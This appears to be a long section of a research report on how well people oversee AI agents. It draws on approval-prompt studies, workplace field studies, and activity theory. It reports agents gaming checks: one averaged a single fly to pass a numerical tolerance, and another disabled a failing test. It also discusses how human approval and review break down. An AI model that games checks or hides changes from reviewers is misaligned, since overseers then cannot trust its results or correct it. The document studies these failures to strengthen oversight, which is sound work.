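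People caught far more of the threats in two other studies. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a game whose players missed one in three threats across 40,000 plays. Each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command, so rarity could explain part of the difference if threats were more common in the game. The object also differed, because the point of the game is to spot threats, whereas Anthropic's testers thought they were there to write code.

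*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* gives clearer evidence of how an action's meaning to the user affects approval. Its participants supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven, but the rate varied by action. Thirty of these 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. They had all answered the same number of prompts with the same share of unwanted actions, so neither load nor rarity can explain the difference, which presumably came from what each action meant to them. Both accounts fit this result, because a call to the airport looks helpful and activity theory isn't needed to explain why people would allow it.

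The approval rate was 93% in March, according to Anthropic, so the rise to 97% would mean that the rejection rate more than halved in about five months. Habit could explain the drop, but the people answering prompts and the commands they saw had also changed. By the summer, 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

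### Owners, deadlines and colleagues

Surveys and interviews offer some evidence on the three features where the accounts disagree, though all of it is self-reported or correlational. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant.

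A general lack of care doesn't easily explain this, since these developers said they took care over the code. Activity theory offers a neat explanation, though this is the report's interpretation and not Wu and colleagues' own. The code is what the developers are working on and will have to answer for, while a command is only a means of producing it. But the difference could also arise because code comes with a diff, which commands usually lack.

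Another survey result fits poorly with activity theory. If people review actions more closely when the object matters more, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems should have been the most careful. But they reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. This may be because they worked in better-protected environments or used agents more, but a prediction based on the importance of the object would still have been wrong.

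How carefully people review an agent's permission requests seems to depend on more than whether the project belongs to them. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 30.8% of respondents said they were more careful with these requests at work than on personal projects. People own their personal projects more fully than their employer's code, so if ownership alone made them careful, we would expect the reverse. Answering to somebody else may matter more, or people may have more to lose at work.

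Some engineers describe doing this. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed customers for Anthropic. One engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for all his own coding, but when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he leaves auto mode and checks each review before it goes out. Another, at the software company Gusto, verifies every step by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure, because "you're still responsible for what happens." These are a vendor's success stories about a few people, and they don't show that the extra checking catches anything. They do fit the prediction that people review differently when colleagues will see the result, at least where those colleagues would mind a mistake.

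A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said that when he has three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything." Both accounts predict this, because the deadline took away his time. In Wu and colleagues' survey, half of the respondents said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who felt pressure to keep up with others were slightly more likely to say this. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would have to pressure people to work fast without giving them less time.

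### An experiment that could separate the accounts

Suppose a researcher recruits 480 working programmers who have each shown that they can pick out dangerous commands from a list, which rules out lack of skill as an explanation. Each then spends two hours extending a program with the help of an agent that stops to ask for permission. The experiment varies three things independently, which makes eight groups of 60.

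**Prompt load.** Half of the participants get 20 prompts and half get 80. One prompt in 20 is dangerous in both conditions, so that a heavier load doesn't also make danger rarer. The main result is whether a participant rejects the last dangerous command of the session. (Those with 80 prompts will have met three others by then, which should if anything make them more alert.)

Half of the participants own the program, in that they designed it themselves the day before and will have to maintain it for a month. The other half take over someone else's program and will hand it on, but they study it until they pass the same test of how it works. Otherwise the owners might do better just because they know the code.

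The researcher can't assume that people who are told a program is theirs will feel that it is. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that students who had used ChatGPT considered 45% of their code their own, compared with 81% for students who had worked without AI. Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Is This Code Mine?*, surveyed 33 students who built applications with agents and found that those who had read more of the code felt more ownership of it. Reading the code may have increased their sense of ownership, or students who already felt ownership may have read more, so the experiment has to assign ownership at random and then ask participants whether they feel the program is theirs. The answer would be useful to practitioners, since the 239 surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) wanted clear statements of who owns an AI-written change.

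**Speed rule.** Half of the participants hear that a good reviewer answers within five seconds, and see a counter showing how long the agent has been waiting. The other half hear that a good reviewer stops anything unsafe. The session clock stops for everyone while a prompt is open, so nobody loses working time by reading it. Pay is the same in all eight groups.

Before the last part of the session, the researcher also gives a random half of each group a 15-minute break. She records catches, how long each prompt stays open, and how often people reject safe commands. Without that last measure, someone who rejected everything would look like a perfect reviewer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends similar measures, including planted errors, for checking human oversight in real organisations.

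The pure attention account would be hard to defend if ownership and the speed rule made a large difference among rested participants with only 20 prompts. If owners without the speed rule caught 50% of the dangerous commands and non-owners with the rule caught 20%, despite having the same skill, knowledge, load and time, a psychologist would have to accept that what people were trying to do had changed how hard they looked. Many psychologists would readily accept that, but they would be conceding the activity theorist's claim about the object.

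The activity-theoretical predictions would fail if the heavier load reduced catches by about the same amount in all four combinations of ownership and speed rule, and neither ownership nor the rule had an effect of its own. This result would count only if participants' answers confirmed that owners felt like owners and that people under the speed rule were trying to be quick. Otherwise, an activity theorist could reply that everyone's real object was to get paid. If the break also restored most of the lost catches, even the prediction about routine would look doubtful, and tiredness would be the better explanation.

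All eight groups might also catch around 14%, as Anthropic's testers did. Since everyone would have proved able to recognise the commands, that result would suggest that the cause was habits people bring with them or the format of the prompt, and it would give little support to either account. It seems most likely that load, ownership and the speed rule would all matter, and the useful question would then be which matters most.

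With 240 people on each side of a comparison, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in catches from 14% to 24%. Anthropic's vendor recruited more than twice as many people in total, so a sample of this size is realistic. Testing whether the speed rule hurts non-owners more than owners would take about four times as many participants for an effect of the same size.

An activity theorist could still object that a rule announced at the start of an afternoon has no history, and so can't produce a contradiction in Engeström's sense. The objection is fair if it is made before the results are known. It means that a failure would count against the predictions in the table but not against claims about how years of deadlines affect a team. To test those claims, a company would have to introduce the speed rule in some teams, chosen at random, and not in others, and plant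 dangerous commands over several months.

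## What field studies of workplaces show about lost control

No company appears to have published a trial that randomly assigns speed rules to teams. Researchers have had to study the effects of months of real deadlines by watching people at work or analysing the records they leave behind. These studies include the colleagues, rules and managers that were missing from the approval experiment with paid testers, but they rarely have a comparison group. None of the researchers below used activity theory, so the activity-theory interpretations of their data are this report's own.

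### A laboratory that tests agents on fruit-fly data

Passi and Singh, who published *The Oversight Fallacy* in July 2026, did part of their fieldwork with biologists and computer scientists in a computational biology laboratory. They followed the team's meetings, discussed results with its members and took field notes. They also interviewed people who build, use and study agents.

The team was testing agents such as Claude Code and Codex, not relying on them for its own research. It turned ordinary laboratory work, such as computing a summary statistic or drawing a plot, into tasks that an agent could attempt repeatedly. Nobody watched the agents continuously. The team examined the outputs and logs afterwards and asked whether a scientist would accept how the agent had done the task.

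The laboratory is an odd place to look for lost control because the team had reference answers, could repeat any run, and was looking for failures. A scientist working to a deadline is in a different position. The fieldwork can show how an agent's mistake gets past a particular check, but not how often people miss such mistakes in routine production.

Passi and Singh hold that effective oversight has four components: knowledge, observation, control and intervention. Overseers need to know what the agent can and can't do, and to see enough of its actions, including the intermediate steps. They need to control how it works, for example by limiting which files it may open. They also need to be able to intervene in time by pausing the agent, redirecting it or undoing its work. Intervention depends on the other components, because a pause button doesn't help overseers who can't tell when to press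 it. Passi and Singh think that the builders of the systems they observed concentrated on intervention, partly because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done.

The list overlaps with the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set. Knowledge and observation are forms of epistemic access, and control and intervention are forms of causal power. But the list includes nothing like self-control or fitting intentions. A reviewer could have all four components and still be a poor overseer, for example if they cared mainly about clearing the queue.

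### One fly stands in for the group

In one task, the agent had to compare flies' forward speed when a small LED was on and when it was off. Tracking software had estimated each fly's speed in every video frame of the experiment. The laboratory's norm is to first average each fly's speed separately for light on and light off, and then average across the flies.

The agent produced a tidy output file with numbers inside the tolerance the team had set around the correct answer, so it would have passed a check of the numbers alone. When the team went through how the agent had reached them, they found that it had skipped the per-fly step. It had chosen one fly with a lot of labelled data to represent the whole group, and that fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average. Ryo (a pseudonym), the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

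Suppose that four flies speed up by 2, 9, 5 and 4 millimetres per second when the light comes on. The average is 5, and an agent that takes the shortcut of looking only at the third fly also gets 5. In the next experiment the figures are 3, 8, 0 and 5. The average is now 4, but the third fly didn't react, so the agent would report that the light has no effect. Even in the first experiment, the biologist can't see that one fly reacted more than four times as strongly as another.

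Data & Society's *Simulated Flies* describes a similar problem in programs that predict how a fly will move. If the fly is walking forward, a program can score well just by predicting that it will keep walking forward.

Someone who checked only the final number in Ryo's task could have rejected the result and would have wanted to reject a bad one, but would have lacked epistemic access. Skill would have helped more than closer attention to the number, which wouldn't have helped at all, because a person who knew the norm could have asked for each fly's figures. The team could also get much of the same protection by changing the task so that the agent must include each fly's averages in the output file.

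### Labels shifted by one frame

In another task, the agent had to decide when a fly's leg was planted on the ground ("stance") and when it was moving through the air ("swing"). It calculated velocity from the tracked position of the leg tip, smoothed the result and labelled the leg as moving when the velocity rose above 20 millimetres per second. It then had to keep only the periods when the fly was walking, which a second file listed, because legs also move during grooming.

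Ryo described an error that can occur when data move between files or programming environments. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. An agent that ignores the difference can shift every label by one frame. If the leg is in the air from frame 101 to frame 104, the labels will show it there from 102 to 105, leaving out the frame when it lifts and including one after it has landed. The code runs without an error, and the plot looks plausible. Passi and Singh say this sometimes happens but don't describe a specific run that it affected.

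Ryo's first check was to plot the left and right front legs together, since they should alternate when a fly walks. The plot is quick to read and would expose many faults. But the legs may still alternate when the labels are off by one frame, as Passi and Singh acknowledge. An overseer could therefore study a sensible plot carefully, know what it should show, and still miss the error. To catch it, the team could give the agent an artificial recording in which the leg lifts at a known frame and see which frame the agent labels.

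### What the activity system adds to the laboratory cases

Passi and Singh explain these cases by distinguishing a method from an agent's "working". A method is an agreed way of doing a task, which other scientists can reproduce or contest. An agent's working is whatever steps it puts together to reach the goal, which may include shortcuts that don't show in the result. They conclude that the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them must share responsibility for making the work open to inspection.

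This explanation already covers most of what an activity theorist would say about rules and community. "Compute per fly, then average" is a norm, and it has authority because biologists wouldn't accept a claim about a group based on one animal. Calling the norm a "rule" and the biologists a "community" adds nothing to the explanation.

The concept of object is more useful. This team wanted to find out what agents can do, while an ordinary fly laboratory wants to find out something about flies. This difference matters for the team's argument about prompts. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task, and asked her colleagues what they would call cheating. A detailed prompt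 can spoil a test of what agents can do, but in a laboratory that wanted a finding about flies, telling the agent exactly how to calculate the average would be careful supervision.

The team's failure rates therefore wouldn't carry over directly to ordinary research. Agents may take fewer shortcuts when scientists spell out the method than they did with the team's minimal prompts. But those scientists may also miss more of the remaining shortcuts, because they have less reason than the team to read the logs.

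An activity theorist might also see a contradiction between the numerical check and the object. Checking the number is a reasonable way to check a student who follows the usual method, because a slip will often produce a wrong number, but it works less well for an agent that may have used a different method altogether. This framing is helpful, but the problem lacks the history that Engeström requires of a contradiction. If an extra column in the output file would largely solve it, it looks more like what Flores-Saviaga and colleagues call a misalignment.

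The theory helps even less with the shifted labels. One could use it to trace the two numbering conventions to communities of programmers with different histories, but to correct the labels, one only needs to know that they are off by one frame.

### A company that doubled its code changes

A software company more closely resembles the invented review team whose agents doubled the number of changes. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of this mid-sized firm, which sells a customer-support platform, told the engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The firm measured productivity by how many code changes per engineer it merged, or accepted into its software, each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 changes by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer produced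 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when AI wrote about 90% of them.

The share of changes that undid earlier ones declined slightly. If doubling the volume of changes had broken the review process, the firm would probably have undone more of what it had accepted. In the 7 or 14 days after their AI-written changes went in, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than to open a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it counts against the simplest version of the claim that a large increase in agent-written code makes reviewers lose control.

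But review itself changed a great deal. The number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Multiplying these shares by the growth in volume shows roughly how many changes were reviewed and commented on for every 100 the firm had handled before.

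| What happened to the change | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed it without a comment | 50 | 145 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, so they were still putting effort into review. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many without commenting. Automated reviewers filled most of the gap, and the share of changes they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

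A silent approval doesn't prove carelessness, because the reviewer may have read the change closely and found nothing wrong. Reviewers also don't seem to have checked AI-written code less carefully than other code. Changes labelled as AI-written received about 9% more comments from people than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

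### What reverted changes fail to measure

A developer reverts a change only if somebody notices the harm, traces it to that change and decides that undoing it is easier than repairing it. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious defect, and that people notice half of these in time and revert them. If weaker review then lets 40 defects through and people notice only a quarter in time, they still revert 10. The revert rate stays at 1% while the number of serious defects doubles. A stable rate is therefore consistent with either unchanged or worse code, and nobody can tell which from the firm's data.

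He and colleagues say that reverts and follow-up fixes miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. They add that the revert share can fall simply because the total number of changes grows. They estimate that, at the April 2026 level of AI use, reverts per developer had risen 1.4-fold and all changes 1.8-fold. Review also helps colleagues learn about one another's code. That learning didn't happen for the changes that no other person read, and reverts can't measure its loss.

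It is therefore uncertain whether the firm lost control. For about a third of the changes, no human reviewer had epistemic access before release. If the automated reviewers are good, the firm may have kept control by no longer having people check everything. However, researchers have only begun to evaluate such reviewers, as He and colleagues note.

An activity theorist would recognise part of this story. A new tool conflicted with the practice of human review, and the firm changed its division of labour in response. But the target had less effect than the theory would suggest. If naming a target had changed the object of the work, developers should have started chasing it in the summer of 2025. Instead, their output rose by about 12% when each of them started using AI, and then grew as they used it more. After allowing for this, the researchers found no further increase they could attribute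 to the announcement. The median change also nearly doubled in size, so developers were not splitting their work into smaller pieces to raise the count. The researchers had no similar test of what reviewers were trying to do, although the theory's claim about lost control concerns reviewers most.

In the public projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, by contrast, the share of agent-written changes that nobody reviewed fell over a similar period. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) examined 9,427 agent-written changes on GitHub and classed 390 of the 1,701 developers involved as "core" because they had contributed most to their project. On average, developers accepted 74.1% of the agents' changes without modifying them. Peripheral developers were more likely than core ones to merge a change without running the project's automatic checks. This could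 be because core developers care more about the project, as an activity theorist might say, or because they know more, as a psychologist might say. The study can't separate these explanations, because people who contribute a lot to a project generally both care more and know more.

### Managing agents at Anthropic

By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic's employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Staff have turned instead to what the researchers call "meta-work", such as building tools to make the agents' activity visible and monitoring chains of automated tasks. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, meta-work grew from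 10% to 22% of what employees do.

Passi and Singh cite another research group's test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The messages came to 7,230 words, or about half an hour of reading at 240 words a minute. A person with several such teams has to rely on a display or summary, and then knows only what its designer thought to include.

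According to the Korean summary, agents also spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, instead attributes 80% of the *delays* in sessions to this waiting, which could be true even if agents hardly ever waited. The Korean version is more likely to be right, because Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, also interprets the research as showing that agents wait for longer than they work.

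Hochstein, who writes about software failures, points out that the researchers don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. This question is important for oversight. A waiting agent does no harm, and the person it is waiting for may be thinking. But if managers see idle agents as waste, they will want quicker answers, and the waiting agents will become another queue to clear. An activity theorist would call that a change in the object of the work. The published figures don't show whether it has happened at Anthropic.

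Hochstein draws on cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science that began in the early 1980s. Its central idea is that automation changes the kind of work people do rather than simply reducing the amount. This idea explains the growth of meta-work at least as well as the activity system does, and with fewer concepts.

Anthropic's staff may also be losing some of the ways people learn to judge an agent's work. The junior share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. In an earlier study of its staff, based on data from 2025, Anthropic found that employees were taking questions to its model Claude before asking colleagues, and that there was less mentoring. However, people are still talking to each other: Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. That increase may have little to do with agents,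 since the company tripled in size over the same year, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news account from 华尔街见闻.

None of this shows that anyone at Anthropic has become worse at overseeing agents. The workforce research used company records, surveys and 17 long interviews, and compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. It found that staff deleted or reverted agents' code no more often than people's code. This finding has the same weakness as the revert figures from the other software company, and Anthropic, which sells the agents, was also studying itself.

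Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports similar reorganisation, based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved rearranging roles and workplaces around Claude. They also described few layoffs but less hiring. Activity theorists would expect a new tool to disturb the rest of the system in this way. But the most valuable arrangement may not be the easiest to oversee.

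### Employees who kept checking

People who work with AI sometimes keep checking it. For the master's thesis *Enacting Large Language Models at Work*, Klenk (2026) shadowed seven employees at a small German electronics manufacturer for 14 hours, in two rounds about six weeks apart, and interviewed each of them. They worked in sales, marketing, engineering and other office jobs, and mostly used ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot in a chat window. These tools mainly drafted text or code on request, so the employees were supervising an assistant and only rarely an agent.

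The employees set the task, let the AI produce a draft, and then checked and edited it. They rarely accepted anything without review. When the AI failed at a step, such as producing a properly formatted document, they did that step themselves. One said that the main work was now "to check whether what the AI does fits". By the second round, their prompts had become more standardised, but they still checked facts and figures.

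That counts a little against the idea that reviewing inevitably becomes a routine people perform without thinking. Six weeks is a short time, though, and people probably check more carefully when a researcher is sitting next to them. The firm also differed from the software company in ways that matter under both accounts of lost control. A psychologist would emphasise that each employee had only a few outputs to check, and an activity theorist that employees were going to use those outputs in their own work.

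Less reassuringly, Klenk found that AI changed who did the work in sales. Trainees and temporary staff used to help research customers' contact details, but with AI one person can do it all. The work is faster, but fewer people see it, and the trainees lose a chance to learn. Klenk also warns of an "Illusion of Competence", in which fluent output makes people look expert in subjects they don't understand. One participant said that AI made them "somewhat of an expert". If people use AI for work they can't judge, they can check every output and still lose control.

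### Radiologists and sepsis nurses before agents

Two hospital ethnographies that predate current AI agents show that people can respond differently to the same sort of system. In a study published in 2022, Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina observed radiologists in three departments of an American hospital, each of which used an AI tool for a different diagnosis. In all three, the tool's results often differed from the radiologists' first judgement, with no explanation, which left the radiologists less certain. In one department, they regularly investigated how the tool's result related to their own reading, and took it into account. Radiologists in the other two departments didn't regularly investigate this, and they made their final decisions without using the tool's results.

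The radiologists who set the results aside hadn't lost control to the machine, but they got little from it. The departments shared a hospital and a profession, so neither of those can explain the difference between them. It may have come from how each department worked, or from the particular tool and diagnosis. The study doesn't show which, because all of these varied together.

Elish, who described the moral crumple zone, and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied Sepsis Watch, a tool at Duke University Hospital that estimated which emergency patients were at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Specialist nurses watched the estimates and telephoned the doctors, who decided on treatment. Elish and Watkins reported in 2020 that a nurse calling a doctor about a possible diagnosis went against the usual hierarchy. The nurses learned when to call and how to word their message so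 that a busy doctor would listen. Elish and Watkins called this "repair work" because it mended the disruption the tool had caused.

The nurses had responsibility without the authority to order treatment, which in the activity-theoretical account is a way to lose control, but here their extra effort helped keep the system working. A manager who saw their calls as wasted time could have ended that effort without changing the software. Both hospital tools only produced an assessment that a doctor still had to act on, so these cases can't show whether people could do similar repair work while an agent carries out hundreds of steps.

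### Which parts of the work system recur

The division of labour changed in almost all of these workplaces. This is weaker evidence for activity theory than it seems, because handing work to a machine changes who does what by definition. A more interesting change is that reviewers at the software company, juniors at Anthropic and trainees at the German firm all took a smaller part in the work than before. However, no researcher traced a missed error to their reduced involvement.

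The more useful finding may be that a check can fail to match the object of the work. The laboratory took a number within tolerance as a sign of a sound method, and the software company took a low revert rate as a sign of sound code. Both signs depend on people working in familiar ways, by following the usual method or reading enough of the code to notice its faults. He and colleagues explain part of this mismatch by Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. But the laboratory team had no reason to want the agent to pass, so pressure on the people doing the checking can't explain the case of the single fly.

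Before a team adopts agents, activity theorists could list the indicators the team relies on, work out which depend on how people do the work, and predict which will stop tracking quality. A careful engineer might draw up the same list without the theory, but the prediction would still be more informative than finding a contradiction after something has gone wrong.

Researchers rarely observed the object directly, although activity theorists treat it as the most important part of the system. In most of these cases, one has to infer it from what people did. The exception is the laboratory's argument about prompts, where people openly discussed what their work was for.

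The choice of sites limits all of these comparisons. Passi and Singh chose science because it makes judgement easier to observe, and they describe instructive failures without saying how many runs went well. The software company did not limit spending on AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry. Samir Passi is also an author of *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, so the agreement between those works and *The Oversight Fallacy* is less independent than it looks.

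Bakhurst's objection also applies to the activity-theoretical readings, because the diagram fits the German firm, where people kept checking, as easily as the software company, where they checked a smaller share. Halverson's question about how much comes simply from watching applies too. To test the readings, researchers would need several teams with similar agents and workloads but different rules or responsibilities. He and colleagues had 28 months of records but did not ask reviewers what they were trying to achieve. Passi and Singh could ask, but the people they observed were not supervising routine production. With both records and reviewers' own accounts from the same teams, researchers could find out whether reviewers' aims changed before or after their comments became rarer.

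## Whether an AI agent is a tool or a participant in the work

Activity theorists disagree about whether an AI agent is trying to achieve anything. They could class it as a tool in the activity system or as a participant in the division of labour alongside people. This choice affects how they explain a loss of control.

If the agent that switched off a failing test is a tool, the reviewer was working on the software through it, and the mediation failed because the tool changed more than she intended and its display hid the change. An obvious fix is to make the test files read-only. If the agent is a participant, she delegated a job to it and the delegation failed. Perhaps nobody specified which files were off limits, and she then relied on the agent's own summary to find out whether it had done the job, which few managers would do with a subordinate. The two participants are also very unequal,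 since the firm can hold only the reviewer responsible.

A team could easily make both repairs, so the classification hardly matters for a single fault. It matters more when people decide how to test an agent before trusting it and who should answer for its mistakes.

### The case for treating only people as subjects

Leontiev held that an activity exists because somebody needs something. In his example of a hunt, the beater's stick may be as necessary as the beater, but only the beater is hungry, so the stick can't be the subject of the activity. Victor Kaptelinin and Bonnie Nardi defended this distinction in their 2006 book *Acting with Technology*, against theorists who describe people and things in the same terms. They returned to it in *Agency* (2012), a chapter for researchers on human-computer interaction.

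Nardi gives a short version of the scheme in *Some Thoughts on Agency*. Beings with need-based agency form intentions to meet their own needs. Those with delegated agency carry out someone else's intentions. Conditional agency is the capacity to produce unintended effects, and everything has it, including an erupting volcano. The same situation can involve more than one kind. A programmer who fixes a bug at her manager's request is acting on the manager's behalf and earning a living, and she may accidentally break something else.

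Nardi wrote this before today's agents existed, but it applies easily to them. An agent that clears temporary files has delegated agency. If it clears the wrong folder, the loss is an effect of conditional agency. Because it has no need-based agency, the usual ways of making a subordinate careful, such as pay, pride or fear of dismissal, don't work on it. Nardi also warned that designing more things makes more unintended effects possible.

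The scheme has two weaknesses for this purpose. First, it grants "social entities", such as companies, a form of need-based agency although they have no biological needs, so one might ask why an AI system can't have needs too. A defender could reply that a company's needs are ultimately those of the people in it. That seems right, but the argument then rests on a view about where needs come from, not on anything an overseer can observe. Second, delegated agency covers both a thermostat and an agent that chooses its own intermediate goals for several hours, so the category doesn't help an overseer, who needs to treat the two very differently.

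### The case for agents as participants

Some activity theorists think initiative matters more than needs. *Out of sync* (2026), a study of student-style teamwork with an AI teammate over five weeks, contrasts assistants that only answer requests with agents that start interactions and keep a role over time. In its activity-theoretical terms, an agent that takes the initiative changes the activity system and redistributes the division of labour. But ordinary tools also change who does what, as the robots at Norros's gear plant did without becoming anyone's colleagues. The AI teammate's initiative also came from a program that prompted it to speak when, for instance, a member fell silent or the group agreed too quickly.

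In *Developing teamwork*, Kaelin, Tewari and colleagues (2024) went further and designed an activity in which a person and an agent had equal influence. Eight people, aged 20 to 71, each planned a week of healthy activities on a tablet with an agent that appeared as a small robot. The person and the agent took turns adding activities to a calendar, and the agent asked the person to explain their choices. After a person had rejected two of its suggestions or accepted four, the agent began removing whatever the person added and proposing activities the person had already rejected. The researchers wanted to imitate the quarrelsome stage that human teams often go through before they settle down.

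The agent then became cooperative again, but only three of the eight people noticed an improvement. The others stayed frustrated, and one decided to "just do my things". Five felt they had been in the lead and preferred it that way. Kaelin and colleagues suggest that the frustrated participants may have started to see the agent as a tool that should follow instructions. If so, an agent's role can change within a 20-minute session, and the person working with it helps determine that role.

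That finding is useful, but it doesn't show that the agent was a subject in Leontiev's sense. The agent was a simple program with eight states, and the researchers wrote its reasons for suggesting exercise. Nardi could describe everything it did as delegated agency. The researchers gave it equal influence by letting it delete people's entries, which one could also see as a flaw in the calendar's design.

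Kaelin and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Walliser and colleagues, in which people who thought of an autonomous agent as a teammate felt and behaved more like a team than people who thought of it as a tool. They were no more effective, however. In a second experiment, teams also did an exercise to clarify roles and set goals, and their effectiveness improved. These results suggest that deciding what the agent is supposed to do helps more than deciding whether it is a tool or a teammate.

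Tewari and Persiani (2026), in *Towards a Foundational Ontology for Identifying and Resolving Contradictions*, offer a compromise. They are building a formal vocabulary that robots and other agents could use to reason about conflicts in a conversation. They widen "subject" to include software that has agency and supports human goals, but their logic uses separate relations for a person, who *has* needs, and an agent, which *adopts* them. This is close to Nardi's delegated agency. It also raises the practical question of whose needs a coding agent adopts, since those of the programmer who typed the request, her employer and the company that trained the agent may conflict.

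### What BP's purchasing staff expected in 2022

When Allen and colleagues planned their 11 interviews at BP, they treated the employee as the subject and AI as the tool. Most of the purchasing staff expected AI to be a better form of automation. They hoped it would take over repetitive tasks or search lists of suppliers, and one thought machines might eventually negotiate with each other. Another welcomed the idea of recommendations but thought it could be dangerous to base decisions on them.

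The interviewees found it harder to see AI as a tool when they imagined more capable systems. Most said at first that BP would own any idea an AI produced for it, but some then wondered whether the developer had a claim, or whether the AI deserved credit. One imagined a trade that went badly wrong and couldn't say whether to blame the data or the software company. Another asked how anyone would give a machine an incentive to hand over information. A colleague suggested threatening to unplug it, then realised that this wouldn't work if the company needed the information.

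Allen and colleagues responded by redrawing the triangle with a future, human-like AI as the subject and the employee as its tool. They argued that tools would then need motivation, which the human workers would supply. This loses the distinction between subject and tool that made the model useful, because a tool with its own motives is no longer a tool in Leontiev's sense. A boss who treats staff as instruments is also a familiar problem, which activity theorists can already describe using the division of labour.

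These interviews are weak evidence about agents, because much of the strain came from speculation about sentient machines. But two of the worries don't depend on sentience. Blame is still hard to divide between a firm and its supplier, as the break-ins during Anthropic's security tests showed. And a stop button that a company can't afford to press is close to what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

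### How developers divide the work with coding agents

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) begins with what four well-known programmers wrote in 2025 about using agents. All four decided for themselves what to build and whether to accept it, and gave agents supporting work. The researchers then surveyed 242 people in August and September 2026, of whom 171 used coding agents. They asked who *should* do each of 19 tasks, on a scale from the human alone to the agent alone. The table gives some of the agent users' answers.

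| Task | Human alone or mainly | About equally | Agent alone or mainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Deciding what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Defining what counts as evidence that it works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Reviewing a change for gaps and risks | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Splitting work into pieces a person can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
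| Implementing and checking with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |

The respondents overwhelmingly agreed that developers must answer for an agent's mistakes. This fits the classical view, in which the person remains the subject and uses the agent. Ververs and colleagues, who don't use activity theory, write, "Agents are tools." They consider the notion of AI autonomy a dead end and think the real problem is whether the agent interprets a prompt as the developer meant it and whether the developer understands the resulting code.

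The same respondents, though, are willing to hand over much of the overseer's own work. Most want a human to make the final decision, but only about a third want a human to do all or most of the reviewing that decision depends on. One respondent feared a job in which "I just sign a contract where the machine says it works." More respondents would give the agent the main part in dividing up the work for review than would keep that part for themselves. An agent that divides up the work influences which changes the reviewer sees together. If it puts a new function in one piece and the removal of an old safety check in another, each may look harmless. Giving the agent this task changes the division of labour, and calling the agent a tool could make that change easy to overlook.

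The sample limits the conclusions, because the researchers recruited through their own contacts and LinkedIn, and 63% of those who named a country worked in Germany. Comparing four prominent bloggers with a broader group a year later can't show that anyone's practice changed. People also said what they thought should happen, which may differ from how they work.

Preferences also depended on the task. When the work was familiar and easy to check, 34% of agent users preferred to solve it together with the agent, and most of the others wanted a clear division of labour. For unfamiliar work with subtle requirements, 78% preferred to collaborate. The same developer may therefore delegate one task to an agent and reason through another with it.

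### Agents that copied cheating from their teammates

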